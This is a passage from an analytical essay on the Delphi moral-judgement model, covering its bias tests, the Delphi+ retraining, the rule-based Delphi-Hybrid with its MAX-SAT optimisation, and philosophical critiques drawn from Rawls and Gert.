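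Some other models are easier to distract. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, morally irrelevant stories, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before 500 situations from Norm Bank. The unpleasant stories made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more than 20 percentage points more likely to answer "It's wrong" than with no story. The rise was still over 15 points compared with neutral stories, so most of the effect came from the unpleasantness rather than the extra text. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, showed no significant change on these situations. Some psychological experiments suggest that smells and noise also sway people's moral behaviour, though critics dispute them. Even so, a forecast of what a population thinks should not depend on an unrelated story.

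Later researchers have mostly accepted the Delphi team's description of its work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, places the journal article among early efforts that treated morality as a prediction problem. But many current tests ask models for their own verdicts. For their Reddit dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the chatbot that it was "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and asked it who was at fault, not what the forum's readers would say.

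*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents a model with dilemmas about whether to report someone, asks separately what is morally right, what people would do and what the model itself would do, then checks whether the answers agree. Delphi's stated subject is a fourth question, what people *think* is right. Delphi's users could only infer that this was what its verdicts meant, whereas a user of a current chatbot can ask that question directly.

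## Correcting bias by adding data and principles

A model that perfectly predicted what American crowdworkers think would also reproduce their prejudices. To counter this, the team included examples from Social Bias Frames in Norm Bank from the start. These examples teach Delphi, for instance, that saying "we should not lower our standards just to hire women" is "problematic". But they make up less than 2% of Norm Bank, and they did not prevent Delphi's offensive answers in the public demo.

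Collecting more judgements can't remove a prejudice that most crowdworkers share. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) compare such a prejudice to a failure to recognise a face. If crowdworkers can't label photographs of a politician correctly, a face-recognition system trained on their labels will misidentify the politician even in clear photographs.

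### Rawls's later method

Bhagavatula and co-authors look for a remedy in Rawls's later work. His 1951 procedure derived general principles from people's judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that moral theory has to "work from both ends", so that principles can also correct judgements. He called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as "the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments" in the light of relevant arguments and theories.

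People can revise both their general principles and their judgments about particular cases. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong but feel sure that it would be right to lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, and so might drop "always" from the principle. Someone else may accept that everyone is equal before the law but feel that a homeless witness deserves less attention in court, and might give up that feeling. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, as only "provisional fixed points".

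Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi works only from the bottom up. They propose to keep the crowd's judgements, which capture the details of situations, and add top-down constraints to counter shared prejudice. Adding constraints is in tension with one of their reasons for working bottom-up, which was to minimise the role of the researchers' own values. Anyone who adds a constraint has to make a moral decision about which popular judgements are prejudices.

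### The human-rights test

To measure Delphi's prejudice, the team needed a standard from outside Norm Bank and chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 templates based on its articles, such as "{identity} have the right to equal pay", and combined each with 213 social identities, including women, homeless people and people from North Korea, to produce 8,094 statements. The team assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration and counted any disagreement from Delphi as evidence of bias.

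Delphi failed on 1.30% of the statements, or about 105. The failure rate was highest for socioeconomic groups, at 6.07%, and poor and homeless people were among the worst affected. Delphi affirmed every right for every gender and sexual orientation. It denied some rights to wealthy people and beautiful people, though less often than to marginalised groups. The team suggests it did so because writers seldom mention privilege unless they want to criticise it.

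When the researchers replaced "have the right" with "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.19%, or about 15 statements. They conclude that Delphi has learned to distinguish the world as it is from the world as people would like it to be. If so, many of the original failures may not have been prejudice. "People from North Korea have the right to free speech" can mean that they are entitled to it or that their government allows it. On the second reading the statement is false, and a model is right to reject it. One of the templates says that members of a group "are held in slavery and servitude", and Delphi passes by disagreeing. Jiang and colleagues add in the 2022 revision that some failures may be misunderstandings of language, which they count as bias because they can't easily tell the two apart. The failures that remain with "should" are better evidence of prejudice, since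 that wording is hard to read as a description of current conditions.

The low failure rate is not very reassuring either. The test checks whether Delphi affirms formal rights, whereas visitors to the demo typed phrases like "black people walking towards you at night". Delphi passed more than 99% of the statements about race and ethnicity and still mishandled that query.

Like the complaint about left-handed eating in India, the test departs from Delphi's stated purpose, because crowdworkers might deny homeless people some right. In the revision, the team admits that it uses prescriptive standards for evaluation, and says that its aims are primarily descriptive, with some allowance for countering social bias. On these subjects, then, the team wants Delphi to answer as people should, even if they would answer differently.

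### Delphi+ and its extra training data

The team first tried to reduce the bias by adding data. They selected 78,131 queries from the demo, of which about 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. Most of the rest were common questions on general subjects. Annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected any answer they thought was wrong. At least three people checked each query, which produced about 200,000 answers, some corrected and some confirmed. The team kept conflicting answers instead of taking a majority vote. They then trained Delphi+ on these answers together with Norm Bank.

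| Statements in the human-rights test | Delphi failed (%) | Delphi+ failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, "have the right" | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07 | 2.02 |
| Continent of origin | 2.96 | 2.30 |
| Country of origin | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Disability | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Religion | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| All groups, "should have the right" | 0.19 | 0.14 |

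The total number of failures fell from about 105 to about 55, and accuracy on Norm Bank stayed the same. Socioeconomic groups benefited most. The failure rate for religion doubled, but the published percentages imply a rise from one failure to two, which may be due to chance.

The journal article presents Delphi+ as a step towards top-down correction, although crowdworkers supplied the new answers. In a footnote to the revision, the authors concede that the approach is "still bottom-up", while the article describes it as "still data driven". The authors call it approximately top-down because the researchers chose the questions to fill gaps in Norm Bank.

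Whether choosing the questions is enough depends on why Delphi went wrong. If Norm Bank contained little about homeless people, Delphi was extrapolating from too few examples, and more answers should help. If the annotators share a prejudice against homeless people, more questions about them will reinforce that prejudice in Delphi. The improvement suggests that a lack of examples was a large part of the problem, at least for rights that most Americans accept in principle. But the published comparison is only between Delphi and Delphi+, so it doesn't show whether the focus on identity mattered or whether 200,000 extra answers on any subject would have done as well. Showing annotators Delphi's answer first may also have made them more likely to accept it.

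### How Delphi-Hybrid reaches a verdict

Delphi could not have picked up some of its worst answers from the crowd's prejudices. It labeled "performing genocide" as wrong, but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as "okay". According to the revision, harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions can flip Delphi's verdict on a terrible one. Delphi has no explicit step for weighing the jobs against the deaths, as a person would.

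Delphi-Hybrid adds explicit reasoning in six steps:

1. A parser splits the description at words such as "if", "because" and "by". The genocide example would become "performing genocide" and "it creates jobs". GPT-3 also writes paraphrases of the whole description, and filters remove those that change its meaning.
2. Delphi classifies the original description, the paraphrases and the separate parts as positive, neutral or negative.
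3. COMET, a model trained on 1.33 million items of common-sense knowledge, infers likely motives, preconditions and consequences. For killing a bear, its inferences include that the person wanted protection and needed a gun.
4. The system counts words in these inferences that relate to moral principles, such as words about killing or pain. Hand-written rules turn the counts into further verdicts. One rule says that if protecting life outweighs killing in the inferences, the action is probably neutral.
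5. All these verdicts become the nodes of a graph, and the system draws a line between any two that are logically inconsistent.
6. An optimisation program decides which nodes to drop, and a majority vote among the remaining nodes gives the final verdict.

The principles behind the rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. The team implemented ten principles inspired by his theory, including prohibitions on killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving.

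In the article's illustration, Delphi judges "shooting a bear to save your child" negative but the paraphrase "defending your child by shooting a bear" neutral. The final verdict is neutral. The final verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi had got wrong in the demo, is negative.

### The optimisation

The program in the last step chooses which nodes to keep so as to maximise this score:

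Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps node *i* and 0 if it drops the node, and wᵢ is the node's weight. Each conflict has its own xᵢⱼ, which can equal 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two conflicting nodes. The score therefore counts both kept verdicts and resolved conflicts. This is a maximum-satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible when they can't all be satisfied.

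The team gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's verdicts on the full description and on each paraphrase, and a weight of 1 to its verdicts on the parts and to the verdicts from rules. The team chose these weights because they worked well on development data.

Suppose that Delphi approves of an action and four nodes of weight 1 disapprove, so that there are four conflicts:

| Choice | Weight kept | Conflicts resolved | Score |
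|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all five nodes | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Drop the four opposing nodes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Drop Delphi's verdict | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The program drops Delphi's verdict and rates the action negative. With only three opposing nodes, all three choices would score 6, and the formula doesn't determine which one the program picks. If it kept everything, the opposing nodes would win the vote by three to one, but if it dropped them, Delphi would win. If a paraphrase repeated Delphi's mistake, removing both verdicts would take seven opposing nodes, assuming each conflicted with both.

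A principle's influence thus depends only partly on its weight. The team implemented each principle in several ways, for example by applying "do not kill" both to the whole description and to one of its parts. On the page that accompanies the code for *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues say that the number of nodes for a principle can depend on "engineering details". The four nodes in the example could all be versions of "do not kill". A programmer who added a fifth version would strengthen that principle without changing its weight.

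### What Delphi-Hybrid improved

The team tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged demo queries that were difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each query, and the team took the majority view as the right answer. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on these queries but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from Norm Bank.

Jiang and colleagues call the gain "relatively sizeable" and the loss "minimal", although the loss is more than half the size of the gain. On a mix of the two kinds of question, Delphi-Hybrid would give more correct answers only if more than about 35% were difficult. The trade may still be worthwhile, because accuracy figures weight all errors equally, and approving of genocide is a much worse error than misjudging someone's manners.

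Prejudice was the authors' reason for turning to Rawls's later work, but the experiment provides little evidence about it. Because the right answers came from a majority of annotators, the test can show that Delphi-Hybrid avoids verdicts most people would reject, but not that it overcomes a prejudice most people share. If a rule correctly led the system to disagree with the annotators, the test would count that as an error. The human-rights test would have been more informative, but the article reports results from it only for Delphi and Delphi+.

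### Who chooses the principles

Gert's principles are a curious choice for correcting common opinion, since he presented them as an account of common morality. They may be more considered than a crowdworker's first reaction, but they still describe what many people already believe. The team says that using them is not an endorsement and that other rules could take their place, but somebody has to argue that a principle is right if it is to overrule popular opinion. The team also considers it an advantage that people could customise the rules to suit their "personal moral preferences". But rules that users can rewrite can't protect other people from those users' prejudices. Someone who disliked the system's principle of impartiality could remove it.

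Delphi-Hybrid also falls short of reflective equilibrium as philosophers understand it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes Nelson Goodman's account of a similar procedure, in which people amend a rule if they cannot accept what follows from it and reject a conclusion if it violates a rule they will not give up. When Delphi-Hybrid drops a node, only the current query is affected. The rule itself does not change, and Delphi remains as likely as before to excuse genocide that creates jobs. The developers did adjust the weights, but to improve results on development data. Delphi-Hybrid is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls narrow reflective equilibrium, which mostly smooths out irregularities in people's initial judgements, than to the wide kind, which requires people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

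People can inspect how the system reached a verdict, which is its clearest advantage over Delphi. They can see that the rule "do not kill" overrode one of Delphi's answers, find the inference that triggered the rule and correct a mistake. The system can also return the whole graph without a final verdict, which may be more honest when principles really conflict, as they do over lying to protect a loved one's feelings. But the graph doesn't explain why Delphi gave its answers, and Delphi's answers about the full description and its paraphrases have the most weight.

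Being able to trace a verdict only partly meets the critics' demand that people be able to challenge it. Schuster and Kilov discuss whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on an organ transplant waiting list. Voters in a referendum can debate a stated policy and know what their votes will do, but crowdworkers who judge individual transplant cases can't know what policy a machine will learn from their judgments. The public could at least debate written rules like those in Delphi-Hybrid. So far, however, only researchers have chosen the rules and weights, and a person harmed by a verdict might discover which rule was responsible but still have nobody to appeal to.
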